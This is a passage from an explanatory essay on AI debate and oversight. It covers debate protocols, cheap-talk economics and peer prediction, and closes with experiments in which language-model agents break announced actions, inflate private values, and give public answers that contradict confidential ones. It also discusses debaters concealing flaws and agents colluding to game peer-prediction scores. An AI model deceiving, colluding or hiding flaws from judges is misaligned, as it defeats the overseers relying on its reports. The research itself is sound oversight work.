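If each agent presents one fact and the manager counts them, the result is a tie unless all five facts point the same way, so the manager has to toss a coin in 30 of the 32 cases. The manager does better by hearing two facts from the agent that wants to switch. The manager then approves the switch only if both facts are among price, punctuality and quality, or if they are solvency and capacity. Any three favourable facts include such a pair, so the manager always approves a switch that deserves approval. The manager also wrongly approves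 a switch in the four cases where the only favourable facts are such a pair.

A rule of reply does slightly better. The agent for the switch presents one fact, and the other agent can defeat it only with certain facts of its own:

| Argument for the switch | Replies that defeat it |
|---|---|
| Price | Punctuality |
| Punctuality | Quality or capacity |
| Quality | Solvency |
| Solvency | Punctuality or capacity |
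| Capacity | Price or solvency |

If the agent for the switch opens with price and its opponent can't reply with punctuality, the manager learns that both facts favour the switch. This rule fails in just three of the 32 cases: when only price and punctuality favour the switch, when only quality and solvency do, and when only price, quality and capacity do.

Under this rule, whichever of the capacity and solvency arguments comes as the reply defeats the other, so the manager can't look up a fixed strength for each argument. An argument's strength depends on whether the opponent was able to answer it, which a judge model misses if it scores each argument separately.

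### A rule for the winner, announced in advance

*Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) studies how a principal should set the rule that decides who wins. Two agents each argue for a different action, and each wants only to win. The facts limit what evidence each agent can submit. The principal doesn't know the facts, but knows which situations are possible, how likely each one is and what evidence would exist in it. Before the debate, the principal publicly commits to a policy that gives each agent's chance of winning for every possible pair of submissions.

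In one example, a politician wants to know whether past rises in the minimum wage coincided with higher or lower productivity. Of 40 rises, 32 support one side and 8 support the other. Two economists know every case, but one wants the minimum wage to rise and the other doesn't. The politician asks each for four cases and checks them all. An economist who submits a case that doesn't support their side loses immediately. But both can easily find four cases that do, so the politician can't tell which side has 32 just by reading them.

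The politician can still find out which economist had more cases to choose from. Heckett and Conitzer suggest that the politician announce a preference for countries with seven-letter names. The number of letters has nothing to do with wages, but the economist with 32 cases is more likely to have some that fit.

One general rule for choosing the winner ranks all possible submissions at random. The principal publishes the ranking before the debate, and the agent that submits the higher-ranked item wins. Each agent does best by submitting its highest-ranked item, whatever the other agent does. The wrong side therefore wins only if it happens to hold the highest-ranked item available to either agent.

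If each economist submits one case, 8 of the 40 available cases belong to the weaker side, which therefore wins 8/40 = 20% of the time. The politician can do much better by ranking bundles of cases. These figures are arithmetic based on Heckett and Conitzer's formula:

| Cases in a bundle | Weaker side's bundles | Stronger side's bundles | Wrong side wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 32 | 20% |
| 2 | 28 | 496 | 5.3% |
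| 3 | 56 | 4,960 | 1.1% |
| 4 | 70 | 35,960 | 0.2% |

With four cases per bundle, the politician still checks only eight cases, but a four-to-one advantage in cases becomes more than 500 to one in bundles.

If the economists also know each other's evidence, another rule works even better. The politician randomly highlights about one in 220 possible bundles. A highlighted bundle beats any unhighlighted one, and for each pair of highlighted bundles, the politician picks the winner at random in advance. On average, the stronger side has about 160 highlighted bundles, while the weaker side usually has none. If the weaker side has one, the stronger side only needs to find one of its own that beats it. Heckett and Conitzer calculate that the wrong side wins at most 35 times in a million.

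Agents that can't see each other's evidence can't choose their submissions as precisely. Heckett and Conitzer construct a game in which the side that should win has m options, the other side has n, and any rule picks the wrong winner with probability at least n/(2m). The random ranking fails with probability n/(m + n), which is less than twice that bound, so no rule can do much better in that game.

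More evidence can hurt the side that should win. In a game based on rock, paper, scissors, the principal can always pick the right winner when the agent that should win has only the option that beats its opponent's. If that agent has all three options, it can no longer infer which one its opponent has, and every rule for picking the winner fails at least one time in six.

A principal might be able to compute the best rule for a small game, but the problem is hard in general. Heckett and Conitzer prove that even deciding whether a perfect rule exists, meaning one that never picks the wrong side, is NP-complete, and no known method solves every NP-complete problem quickly. Calculating how often a given rule fails is much easier, although the time still grows with the size of the game's description. In the wage example, a full table of winners would have about 65 million rows and as many columns.

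The random ranking doesn't need such a table. A program could rank each bundle with a hash function, which turns any text into a seemingly random number. Each case would need a fixed identifier, or an agent could reword the same case until it received a high rank.

A larger problem is that the rule picks the side with more items of evidence, which isn't always the right side. Proof that the new timber supplier is insolvent should outweigh thirty punctual deliveries, but a random ranking would treat it as one more item. The rule makes sense when the items have similar weight.

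The principal also has to keep to the rule. Suppose an economist wins under the ranking, but the politician finds the loser's cases more impressive. If the economists expect the politician to overturn the verdict, they will submit their most impressive cases, and the result will no longer show who had more cases to choose from. A program can apply the ranking mechanically. A manager who has to answer for the timber contract may find it harder to decide by an arbitrary list, and a language model instructed to follow the list may still respond to a good argument.

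Heckett and Conitzer assume that the principal can enforce any policy, but acknowledge that this is often unrealistic. In a debate with turns, for instance, the principal sees only how an agent answered the actual opening statement, so no rule can reward or punish the agent for how it would have answered a different one.

### Narrowing a dispute to one step

Some arguments are too long for a judge to check. Debate by recursion splits the argument into parts, picks one part, splits that again, and so on until the judge can check the part that remains.

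Suppose an agent claims that last year's 1,024 timber deliveries cost £410,000, and its opponent disagrees. The agent must give one total for the first 512 deliveries and another for the rest, and the manager checks only that they add up to £410,000. If the overall total is false, at least one of the two must be false, so the opponent picks a half with a false total. After ten such steps, they are arguing about a single delivery, and the manager checks one invoice. Irving and colleagues describe the same procedure for counting the prime numbers up to a very large limit, where the judge tests only one number.

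"AI safety via debate" proves a general result about which problems a judge can decide by judging a debate. In complexity theory, a polynomial-time judge is one whose work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question. Without help, such a judge can solve any problem in the class P. It can also check a proposed solution to any problem in the class NP, which includes P. PSPACE, which contains both, is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponentially many steps. For any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for whom optimal play in a debate of polynomial length leads to the right answer.

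Irving and colleagues present this result as an analogy. It shows how far a limited judge could get with perfect debaters, but an honest debater might have to do an exponential amount of work to play perfectly. A dishonest debater could then win because the honest one runs out of computing power.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial amount of work to win, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements also stays constant however long the argument becomes. In the paper's example, a model drafts a contract in which a misplaced comma could cost millions, and a person reads only a small, fixed number of sentences. Other versions of the protocol allow for human judgements that vary at random.

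The honest debater must be able to write out the entire argument in a form that people could check given enough time. Brown-Cohen and his colleagues consider plans an especially important case. A model proposes a plan and then argues, perhaps at great length, that carrying it out will have the desired outcome. After training, they would run the debate without human judgement and trust the plan unless the other model points out a flaw. A flawed plan would therefore be carried out if the other model missed the flaw or chose not to mention it.

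### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Recursion depends on the honest agent being able to tell which part of a false argument is wrong. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which it can't. A dishonest agent claims that a very large number is prime, although it is the product of two large primes. Both agents can run a quick test showing that the number isn't prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. The dishonest agent splits the possible factors into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest agent doesn't know which one to challenge.

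An obfuscated argument contains an error that no one can locate. For example, a profit forecast built on 500 assumptions may be obviously too high without anyone being able to point to the wrong assumption. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that such arguments arose naturally in earlier experiments. The 2023 protocol avoids the problem by making the agents write out everything in full, which gives up the main advantage of recursion.

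In prover–estimator debate, the prover splits its claim into subclaims. Its opponent, the estimator, gives the probability of every combination of true and false subclaims, and no longer has to find the flaw. The prover then chooses one subclaim and predicts whether the estimator has rated it too high or too low. In the next round, the prover splits this subclaim, and the estimator's new probabilities imply a new probability for it. The game is zero-sum, and the prover gains if the probability has moved in the predicted direction and loses if it has moved the other way. In the last round, a human judgement replaces the estimate.

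Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither agent knows which. The estimator can rate each subclaim as 90% likely to be true and still be certain that they are not all true, so it gives the main claim a probability of zero without finding the flaw. The prover will probably pick a true subclaim, but it gains little because the estimator is wrong about that subclaim by only 10 percentage points. If the prover does the same in the next round, the estimator is wrong by only one point. The prover also receives a reward at the start if its answer agrees with the estimator's view of the main claim, which it will miss if it lies.

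The same defence can defeat an honest prover. If ten subclaims are all true and the conclusion depends on all of them, the estimator can still give the same probabilities as before, each only slightly wrong. The protocol can't distinguish this argument from the dishonest one, so it rejects both.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore need the honest prover's argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong. A chain of ten steps that must all hold has a ρ of 10. In their example of a stable argument, two-thirds of all studies find that a drug works. A quarter of these positive studies would have to be wrong before they were no longer a majority, which gives a ρ of 4 however many studies there are.

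Under the protocol's assumptions, an honest prover with a stable argument can beat any estimator. Against a dishonest prover, an estimator with somewhat more computing power can win on average, even if the argument is unstable. The protocol is therefore more likely to reject a good plan than to accept a bad one. It could reject many good plans, since many plans have a long series of steps that all have to work. Rejecting a plan is also only as safe as the default action. If the old timber supplier is about to go bankrupt, for example, keeping the contract is no safer than switching.

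The mathematics also suggests that training could be slow. An honest prover is guaranteed an expected reward of only 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of times the debate splits a claim. With three splits, this is 1/256 for a ρ of 4 and 1/10,000 for a ρ of 10. In the proof, the estimator's work grows in proportion to 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each step, and this factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten.

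The original version of the theorem defined stability incorrectly, which made the main result wrong. A revision in July 2026 corrected the error, and the guarantee now covers equilibria in which the prover commits to a strategy first and the estimator chooses its best response. The proof shows that a good strategy for the estimator exists by describing how to construct it, but nobody can carry out the construction because every step requires the true answers. Training would have to find such a strategy in another way.

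### An attempt to train it

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to do this in what they describe as the first complete test of prover–estimator debate with trained language models. The prover and the estimator both started as copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, which is very small by current standards. Guan and Hou also tried versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters. The models debated answers to multiple-choice questions about passages that were often several thousand words long, and larger commercial models checked the final subclaims.

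In the paper's summary, Guan and Hou report that the agents consistently failed to reason truthfully and settled on strategies that were uninformative or exploited the estimator's weaknesses, even though the rewards followed the theory. The detailed results support a weaker conclusion, that the prover learned little or nothing rather than learning a bad strategy. Its reward stayed mostly negative or near zero, and its behaviour barely changed from that of the original model. Guan and Hou write that an untrained prover would probably have done about as well.

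The estimator did little better. Its accuracy stayed around 60%, and the error in its probabilities fluctuated throughout training. In a published debate between the 3-billion-parameter models, the prover's subclaims were barely related to the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave each one a probability close to 50%.

The rewards also only partly followed the theory. Guan and Hou trained the estimator to give accurate probabilities by penalizing the squared difference between each probability and the truth. In the protocol, the estimator instead receives the negative of the prover's reward. The protocol is meant to produce accurate probabilities, but rewarding them directly creates a different game from the one in the theorem. To reflect the stability requirement, the checking models voted several times on each final subclaim. Voting can reduce random errors in the checks,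 but it doesn't make an argument less dependent on a single step.

Guan and Hou conclude that the failure is structural and not just a matter of scale. This is hard to accept because, by their own account, the models were small, the debates were short, and the final checks were unreliable. They also planted no hidden flaws, so the experiment did not test whether the protocol works against obfuscated arguments.

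An equilibrium guarantee doesn't ensure that training will find the right strategies, and the experiment illustrates this gap. An agent that can't yet write a coherent subclaim rarely receives the rewards that would teach it to write good ones. A single failed implementation can't show which of its many parts caused the failure, or whether stronger models would get past this stage.

Guan and Hou suggest testing those parts separately next time. A designer would first make sure the final checks give consistent results, then train the estimator alone until its probabilities are accurate, and only then train the prover against it.

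### Which claims a judge can check before the action

All these methods depend on whether the judge can check something at the end. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give an example in which this works well. One agent submits a large change to a program, and another claims that a certain function returns the wrong value. The agents narrow their dispute to a call to a software library, and then to whether the version in use matches its documentation. The judge can look up the version without reading the rest of the code.

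Code is unusually easy to check because a program can test it, so the experiments in *When does debate help a weak judge?* used code and logic puzzles. Research proposals, experimental plans and long tasks for agents motivated the work, but answers to these are difficult to judge.

A dispute about the timber contract would probably end in a mixture of checkable and uncheckable claims. The manager can look up past deliveries in the records, ask for proof that the supplier is solvent, and read the contract to see what it commits the company to. But whether the supplier will deliver on time next March is a forecast. The agents can divide it into smaller forecasts about the kiln, the lorries and the weather, but the manager can't check any of these before having to sign.

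The manager can still check the evidence behind a forecast, such as how often the supplier was late in previous winters. This helps if next winter is likely to be similar. It also helps if the forecast rests on many separate pieces of evidence, like the drug studies, so one mistake doesn't overturn it. If the forecast depends on a single assumption about the future, the debate should at least reveal that assumption so the manager can decide whether to take the risk.

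Sometimes the manager can also replace a forecast with something checkable. The manager can't check a promise to deliver on time, but can read a signed contract with a penalty for delay. The contract doesn't guarantee punctual deliveries, but it makes late ones cost the supplier money. A small trial order would provide evidence about the supplier before the company commits.

Irving and colleagues propose a separate debate before each action in a series, because an agent may need to see the result of one step before it can work out the next. A trial order, for example, could settle a question that nobody could have answered in the first debate. The approach works only if the early steps are easy to reverse.

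Making arguments easier to check can also make them less accurate. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, discuss earlier work in which models trained to give checkable answers were right less often than models trained only to be right. They propose leaving the solving model unchanged and training a second model to translate its solution into a checkable form. For a decision about an action, the translation would also have to be faithful to the first model's reasoning, because a checkable argument for switching suppliers is of little use if the model recommended the switch for other reasons.

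## Why agents with different goals misreport what they know

A manager who can't check an agent's claim can still ask whether the agent would gain by making it if it were false. That depends on how far the agent's goals differ from the manager's, and economists have worked out how much information still reaches the manager.

### How much an uncheckable message can tell

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied cheap talk between an informed sender and a receiver who acts on the messages. Suppose the furniture maker's workshop will need between 0 and 100 cubic metres of timber next month. Every amount is equally likely, and only the workshop's agent knows how much it will need. The purchasing manager wants to order exactly that amount, while the agent wants 5 cubic metres more as a reserve. For each of them, the loss grows with the square of the difference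 between the order and the amount they want.

Agents can't credibly report exact figures here. If the manager believed the figures, an agent whose workshop needs 40 would report 45. If the manager expected this and subtracted 5, the agent would report 50, and so on until the manager could learn nothing from the reports.

Vague messages can give an agent a reason to tell the truth. Suppose the agent can say only "a little", "some" or "a lot", and the manager responds by ordering 6.7, 30 or 73.3 cubic metres. An agent whose workshop needs 40 would like to get 45. Saying "some" would get it 15 too few, but saying "a lot" would get it about 28 too many, so the agent truthfully says "some".

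Each boundary between messages must lie where the agent is indifferent between the two neighbouring orders. If the need is measured on a scale from 0 to 1 and b is the extra amount the agent wants, the range of needs covered by each message must be 4b longer than the one below it, as Wolitzky (2024) shows in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course. If the lowest range has length x, N ranges have a total length of Nx + 2N(N−1)b, which must equal 1. Since x must be positive, N messages are possible only if 2N(N−1)b < 1.

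In the timber example, b is 1/20. The left-hand side is 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so the agent can use at most three. The ranges are 0 to 13.3, 13.3 to 46.7 and 46.7 to 100, and the manager orders the midpoint of whichever range the agent names. An agent that wanted only 1 extra cubic metre could use up to seven messages, one that wanted 10 could use up to two, and one that wanted 25 or more could tell the manager nothing useful.

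The agent also loses from this. With three messages, the typical (root-mean-square) error in the order is about 13 cubic metres, compared with 29 if the agent says nothing. If the agent could commit to telling the truth, every order would be only 5 short of what the agent wants. But once the agent knows the actual need, it gains by inflating the figure, and the manager knows this.

Even when three messages are possible, the result may be a babbling equilibrium, in which the manager ignores them all. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) describes later work by Navin Kartik that gives some reason to expect more informative communication. Kartik added a penalty for lying to the model and found that, as this penalty shrinks towards zero, only the most informative outcome remains, provided that higher needs never lead to lower reports. Blume and his colleagues also found that an unreliable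 channel can help. In an early example by Roger Myerson, the sender has a carrier pigeon that arrives half the time and sends it in only one of two situations. If no pigeon arrives, the receiver can't tell whether it got lost or was never sent, and this doubt makes communication possible where reliable messages would have failed.

An agent that wants a sale regardless of the facts can still give useful information about which product to buy. In an example from Wolitzky's lecture, a seller has two goods whose values to the buyer are independent and equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The buyer will take at most one. If the seller says which is better, the chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and both sides gain. A timber supplier's agent could similarly give honest advice about two grades of oak, as long as it earns the same on both. Wolitzky warns that the seller may stop being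 honest if what it wants changes even slightly.

### Asking a second informed agent

Krishna and Morgan asked in *A model of expertise* (2001) whether it helps to consult a second biased expert after the first. It never helps if both lean the same way, but always does if they lean in opposite directions. Even then, one statement from each doesn't reveal everything they know, though letting them rebut each other can. So the manager would learn nothing more from a second workshop agent that also wants a reserve, but could learn something from a finance agent that wants to keep orders low.

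Battaglini showed in 2002 that two agents may reveal everything they know if the decision has more than one dimension. Suppose the manager has to choose both the size of an order and its delivery date. One agent wants a larger order but doesn't care about the date, and the other wants an earlier date but doesn't care about the size. The manager can ask each agent about the choice it doesn't care about. Battaglini's result also covers cases where an agent cares about both choices, as long as the two agents' biases point in different directions and are not exact opposites.

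If both agents know the exact facts, a disagreement between them proves that at least one is lying. Wolitzky describes an equilibrium in which both tell the truth because the manager would respond to any disagreement with an action they both dislike. This equilibrium fails when the agents observe the facts with small errors, because honest agents then disagree too. Lu (2017) looked for equilibria that survive under many possible beliefs about such errors. He found that the manager still learns only part of the information, as with a single agent, and that the best pair of agents has small, opposite biases.

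### Two agents and a patch

An invented example shows how a difference in goals can cause useful information to be lost. Agents A and B are considering whether to deploy a software patch that has a 0.6 probability of being sound. Each agent runs its own test, which gives a good or bad signal and is right 80% of the time. The two tests err independently. Deploying a sound patch is worth 4 to A and 1 to B. Deploying a flawed one costs each of them 4, and waiting is worth 0. B decides after hearing A's report.

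If p is the chance that the patch is sound, deploying is worth 4p − 4(1 − p) to A, which is positive when p is above 0.5. To B it is worth p − 4(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 0.8. B needs to be more confident because it has less to gain. The two signals can combine in three ways:

| Signals | How often | Chance the patch is sound | A prefers to | B prefers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
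| Both good | 40% | 96% | Deploy | Deploy |
| One good, one bad | 32% | 60% | Deploy | Wait |
| Both bad | 28% | 9% | Wait | Wait |

Mixed signals cancel out and leave the original 60%, which is enough for A to want to deploy but not enough for B. Suppose B believes A's reports. If A has a bad signal and admits it, B will wait. If A calls it good, B will deploy whenever its own signal is good, which is what A wants. If B's signal is also bad, B will think there is one good signal and one bad one and still wait, so the lie doesn't hurt A. A therefore reports "good" whatever its signal.

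B can work this out and ignores A. After a good signal from its own test, B puts the chance that the patch is sound at 86%, which is enough for it to deploy. If both agents reported honestly, B would deploy only after two good signals, for an expected payoff of 0.384 × 1 − 0.016 × 4 = 0.32. Using only its own signal, B expects 0.48 × 1 − 0.08 × 4 = 0.16. B loses half of its expected payoff, even though both agents ran their tests and both would prefer to avoid a flawed patch.

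A's expected payoff is 1.60, slightly more than the 1.47 it would get by being honest, because B now deploys in half of the mixed cases. A therefore has no reason to look for a way to prove its honesty, whereas the agent in the timber example would have welcomed one, because both sides lost from the lack of trust.

If A makes the decision instead, B gains by reporting a good signal as bad, because A would deploy on mixed signals. If A's signal is good, A will still deploy, which B also wants. If A's signal is bad, B's lie prevents a deployment that B considers too risky. A then ignores B's reports and gets a payoff of 1.60, instead of the 1.73 it would get with honest reports.

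### Fines, audits and shared losses

Kartik notes in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* that most theories of communication assume either that agents can't lie or that they can lie without penalty. A fine for lying puts a debate between these two cases, and the patch example shows how large the fine needs to be.

When A has a bad signal, the chance that B has a good one is 0.16/0.44, or 36%. The lie changes the decision only in that case, and deploying on mixed signals is worth 4 × 0.6 − 4 × 0.4 = 0.8 to A. The expected gain from lying is therefore 0.36 × 0.8, or about 0.29. A tells the truth if the probability of detection times the fine is at least this gain. If the principal inspects A's test log for one patch in ten, and the log always exposes a lie, the fine has to be at least 2.9. If the principal inspects the log for every second patch, a fine of 0.58 is enough.

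Real audits sometimes accuse honest agents, so the deterrent effect of a fine depends on how much more likely A is to be fined when lying than when honest. If a liar has a 10% chance of being fined and an honest agent has a 4% chance, the fine has to rise from 2.9 to about 4.8 to deter A. The principal also has to keep auditing after the lies have stopped, even though every inspection then looks like a waste of money. Honest reports raise B's payoff by 0.16 per patch, so if the principal shares B's goals and inspects one patch in ten, each inspection is worth up to 1.6.

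Another option is to increase A's penalty whenever a deployed patch turns out to be flawed, whatever A reported. An extra penalty of 2 reduces A's expected payoff from deploying on mixed signals to 4 × 0.6 − 6 × 0.4 = 0, and anything above 2 makes A prefer to wait, as B does. Nobody needs to inspect what A saw. With honest reports, a flawed patch is deployed only 1.6% of the time, so the extra penalty lowers A's expected payoff by about 0.03 per patch. But the principal has to notice the flaw. If half of all flaws are never discovered, the extra penalty has to double.

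### When different goals do no harm

The extra charge removes the reason to lie without giving A and B the same goals. Neither can gain by lying if they want the same action after each combination of signals. Suppose a sound patch is worth 3 to B, so that B deploys above 57%. A and B still value patches differently, but both want to deploy on mixed signals. If their thresholds are 62% and 95%, both want to wait unless both signals are good. Thresholds of 59% and 61% are much closer together, but they cause a conflict because mixed signals imply a 60% chance that the patch is sound, which is high enough for only one of the agents to want to deploy.

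A third independent test can remove the conflict because three signals can't tie. Two good signals and one bad put the chance of soundness at 86%, while one good and two bad put it at 27%. With the original payoffs, A and B then always agree on the decision. If the others report honestly, A would now do worse by calling a bad signal good, because the lie changes the decision only when the true chance of soundness is 27%. B's expected payoff rises to 0.37. A fourth test would make ties possible again and restore A's reason to lie.

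More detailed reports can have the opposite effect. If each test gave a score out of 100, some pairs of scores would put the chance of soundness between 50% and 80%, and A would be tempted to overstate its own score. Wolitzky makes the same point with a case that has four evenly spaced possible facts. Suppose the workshop can need only 0, 25, 50 or 75 cubic metres of timber. An agent that wants 5 extra will report the need truthfully, because the next figure up would bring 20 more than it wants. It will lie only if it wants more than 12.5 extra.

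### The order of speaking and the power to block

The figure of 0.29 applies when A has to report before it learns B's signal. If B speaks first and says "good", A knows that a lie will change the decision, so lying gains it the full 0.8, and a fine that was large enough before is now too small. If B says "bad", A has no reason to lie, but this does not prevent the harmful lies A tells when B says "good". The principal should therefore collect A's report before A hears from B, or have both submit sealed reports at the same time.

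The voting rule also affects which agent lies. Suppose A and B must both vote for the patch before anyone deploys it. B can block every mixed case, so A again has to persuade B, and again calls every signal good. B doesn't need to lie because it has a veto. If either agent can deploy the patch alone, B lies instead, because it has to persuade A to hold back.

Austen-Smith and Feddersen studied this problem in 2006 for committees that debate before they vote. Members have private information and may be unsure of one another's preferences. A unanimity rule can support fully honest debate only if everyone knows that all members always want the same thing. Majority rule can support it in some cases where preferences differ, because members' uncertainty about one another makes lying risky.

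In a variation on the patch example, suppose A doesn't know whether the second test and the decision will go to B or to C, who has the same payoffs as A. If C decides, a false "good" from A will lead C to deploy when both signals are bad. When A's signal is bad, lying therefore lowers A's expected payoff by 2.11 if C decides, but raises it by 0.29 if B decides. A is better off telling the truth if there is more than a 12% chance that C will decide. The principal could create this uncertainty on purpose by drawing the deciding agent at random after A has reported. C would sometimes deploy patches that B would rather not risk, but if C's chance of being drawn were close to 12%, B's expected payoff would still be about 0.28.

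A veto removes that protection because the most reluctant committee member decides the outcome, however many members there are. Any member more eager to act therefore knows which way to lie. Designers like a veto because it lets a single cautious agent stop a dangerous action, but that agent can't rely on what the others tell it.

### Rewarding reports that predict other reports

Sometimes nobody can inspect the agent's test, and people learn the truth about the patch too late or never. Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, rewards an agent for how well its report predicts another agent's report.

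The chance that B's signal is good is 71% if A's is good and 36% if A's is bad. The system can therefore treat A's report as a forecast of the chance that B will report "good", which is 71% if A says "good" and 36% if A says "bad". A starts with one point and loses the squared difference between this forecast and B's report, which counts as 1 for good and 0 for bad. As long as B reports honestly, calling a bad signal good lowers A's expected score by (0.71 − 0.36)², or about 0.12. Each point must be worth at least 2.4 to A to outweigh the gain of 0.29 from lying.

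But the agents can also earn points by agreeing to ignore their tests. If both always say "good", A scores 0.92 on average, compared with 0.78 when both are honest. In 2013, Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed a remedy that compares reports across several tasks. An agent gains a point when its report matches the other's on the same patch and loses one when its report on one patch matches the other's on a different patch. Two agents that always say "good" then score 1 − 1 = 0. Honest agents match 68% of the time on the same patch and 51% of the time on different ones, so they score 0.17 on average.

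Shared errors are harder to deal with. Suppose A and B are copies of a model that mistakes tidy code for sound code, and half of all patches are tidy. Their reports always match on the same patch and match half the time on different patches, so they score 0.5, almost three times as much as honest agents with independent tests. If A then finds a flaw in a tidy patch, reporting it lowers A's score because B will miss the flaw. Peer prediction rewards any judgment the agents share, including a mistaken one. Using different models and separate evidence reduces the problem, but the principal still needs some independent checks to find out whether the agents agree because they are right or because they share an error.

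### Experiments with language models

Language models don't calculate equilibria before each message, so experiments are needed to find out whether they lie when lying would benefit them. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of five agents in six games of ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan. The agents then announced their actions one at a time, and each chose what to do after reading all the announcements. Agents were free to act differently from what they had announced. The experiment covered 126 combinations of game, models and speaking order, with 20 trials of each.

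In one game, five agents play diners who split a restaurant bill equally. Each does better by ordering the expensive meal, but they earn 3.00 each if all order the cheap one and 2.00 each if all order the expensive one. When all five agents ran on GPT-5.2, they acted differently from what they had announced 96.7% of the time. In a game where everyone's reward depended on the least effort anyone made, the same model did so 15.3% of the time. Depending on the game, the rate ranged from 0% to 61.9% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 10.2% to 98.6% for Llama 4 Maverick.

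In the games with the most broken announcements, the agents had already described the switch in their private plans more than 90% of the time. But the models wrote these plans for the experiment, and the plans may not reflect what produced the decisions. The agents were also told to maximise their own outcome and to plan their action and their announcement separately, which may have suggested making the two differ.

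Breaking an announcement didn't always hurt anyone. In the restaurant game, groups of Llama agents announced the expensive meal, ordered the cheap one and earned 2.99 each. Harm appeared when models that used announcements differently played together. A single Llama agent among four GPT-5.2 agents apparently took their announcements as promises, and it earned 0.82 per round while each of the others earned 2.37. Among Claude agents, it earned 0.02 and they earned 2.62. When it spoke last, after seeing every other announcement, its earnings fell to 0.23 among the GPT-5.2 agents and −0.10 among the Claude agents.

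Over repeated rounds, agents sometimes became honest without cooperating. When one Claude agent played with four GPT-5.2 agents, both models at first announced the cheap meal and ordered the expensive one in about 90% of cases. By the fourth round they truthfully announced the expensive meal. Their ratings of one another's trustworthiness rose from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5, but they still earned 2.00 each.

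Shi and colleagues measured whether agents did what they said they would. All the agents knew the rules and payoffs, so none had a private fact to report, unlike A in the patch example. The results matter most for what happens after a debate, when an agent that has agreed to one action can still take another.

*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) came closer to testing fines. In its valuation task, two copies of a model divided 100 tokens. Each had a private value per token and, after three rounds of discussion, stated a value. The tokens were then divided in proportion to the stated values, so exaggerating brought a larger share. An agent counted as lying if it overstated its true value by more than 10%. The experimenters set the expected penalty for misstatement (the chance of detection times the fine) at 0, 80 or 250 points. A penalty of 80 roughly cancelled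 the largest possible gain from lying, and 250 made lying a clear loss.

Across 5,400 runs with six models, lying fell to nearly zero at a penalty of 250 for every model except Llama 3.3 70B, whose behaviour barely changed. Llama lied in 9.5% of cases overall, slightly less than Claude Opus 4.7 at 11.9%, so a low rate of lying didn't mean that a model responded to the penalty. Only 6% of Claude's lies exceeded the truth by more than 200 points, compared with all of Gemini 3.1 Pro's, and some models stated figures as high as a trillion.

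Zaman and colleagues also conclude that just telling a model what it is graded on has little effect. In four other tasks, sentences such as "Your final token balance is your only performance metric" changed behaviour much less than the penalty did. But the penalty was also just text in the prompt, since the models never received any tokens. It differed because the prompt made it part of the rules of the game and gave a number that the model could weigh against its gain. A fifth task, in which a committee chose between candidates, doesn't fit the conclusion. The paper's main text counts the incentive in this task as a real change in rewards, but an appendix describes it as a change in wording only, and it had a considerable effect. The technical names in the appendix also suggest that two of the six models may have been older versions than labelled.

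A test of honesty in one setting is also a poor guide to honesty in another. Zaman and colleagues ranked the six models by how much they manipulated in each of five tasks, and the rankings were almost unrelated (average correlation 0.055). The model that manipulated most in a debate manipulated least when selling a product.

Unlike in the two earlier experiments, the models in *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues, 2026) had no payoffs to pursue. Two copies of a model spent five rounds discussing a decision, such as whether to promote an employee or submit a manuscript. At each turn, the agent gave a confidential answer, which the other agent would never see, and then a public one. In some runs, the instructions described a relationship that made it awkward for one agent to disagree, for example because the other's support mattered to its career.

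That agent's public and confidential positions differed 39.9% of the time with such a relationship and 2.8% of the time without it. When the relationship supported the agent's own position, they differed 0.5% of the time, so extra background alone didn't cause the difference. The study covered ten models in 750 runs, and the models varied widely. When the pressure came from past favours, Gemini 3.1 Pro's public and confidential answers differed in 92% of turns and Claude Opus 4.6's in 9.3%. Each of these two figures comes from 75 turns in only 15 conversations, so they are less certain than they look.

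In one of the promotion debates, an agent wrote confidentially that it had publicly supported the candidate to "honor my sponsor's influence", although it still found the evidence insufficient. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues don't treat the confidential answer as the model's true belief, since it is also a response to a prompt. Either way, a judge or a vote based on the public answers would miss the objection. Agents can also give way to one another without any motive to lie, but here only the audience changed between the two answers. A principal could leave relationships like sponsorship out of the agents' instructions, or collect each agent's view in confidence before the discussion starts. The study didn't test either measure.

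## Choosing the judge

The judge of a debate usually knows less than the agents and can't be sure that they are honest. To find out whether debate helps, experimenters compare the judge's verdict with that of a similar judge who heard from only one adviser or from none.

### One adviser or two

In consultancy, a single adviser argues for one answer, and the judge can often ask questions before deciding. In most experiments, the adviser has to defend the right answer half the time and the wrong one the other half, so a judge who always believed the adviser would be right half the time. In open consultancy, the adviser works out its own answer and defends it. The purchasing manager would be the judge in an open consultancy if only the agent that proposed the cheaper timber supplier reported.

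Debaters may have an advantage over the judge because they have read something the judge hasn't, such as the delivery records. They may also be better at the task, as when a weak model judges a strong model's mathematics. The early successes of debate came from experiments with hidden documents. In the standard set-up, which Julian Michael describes in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the debaters have read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the judge hasn't, and they can show the judge certified quotations from it. When the debaters came from New York University's debate team, people judged significantly more accurately after a debate than after consultancy.

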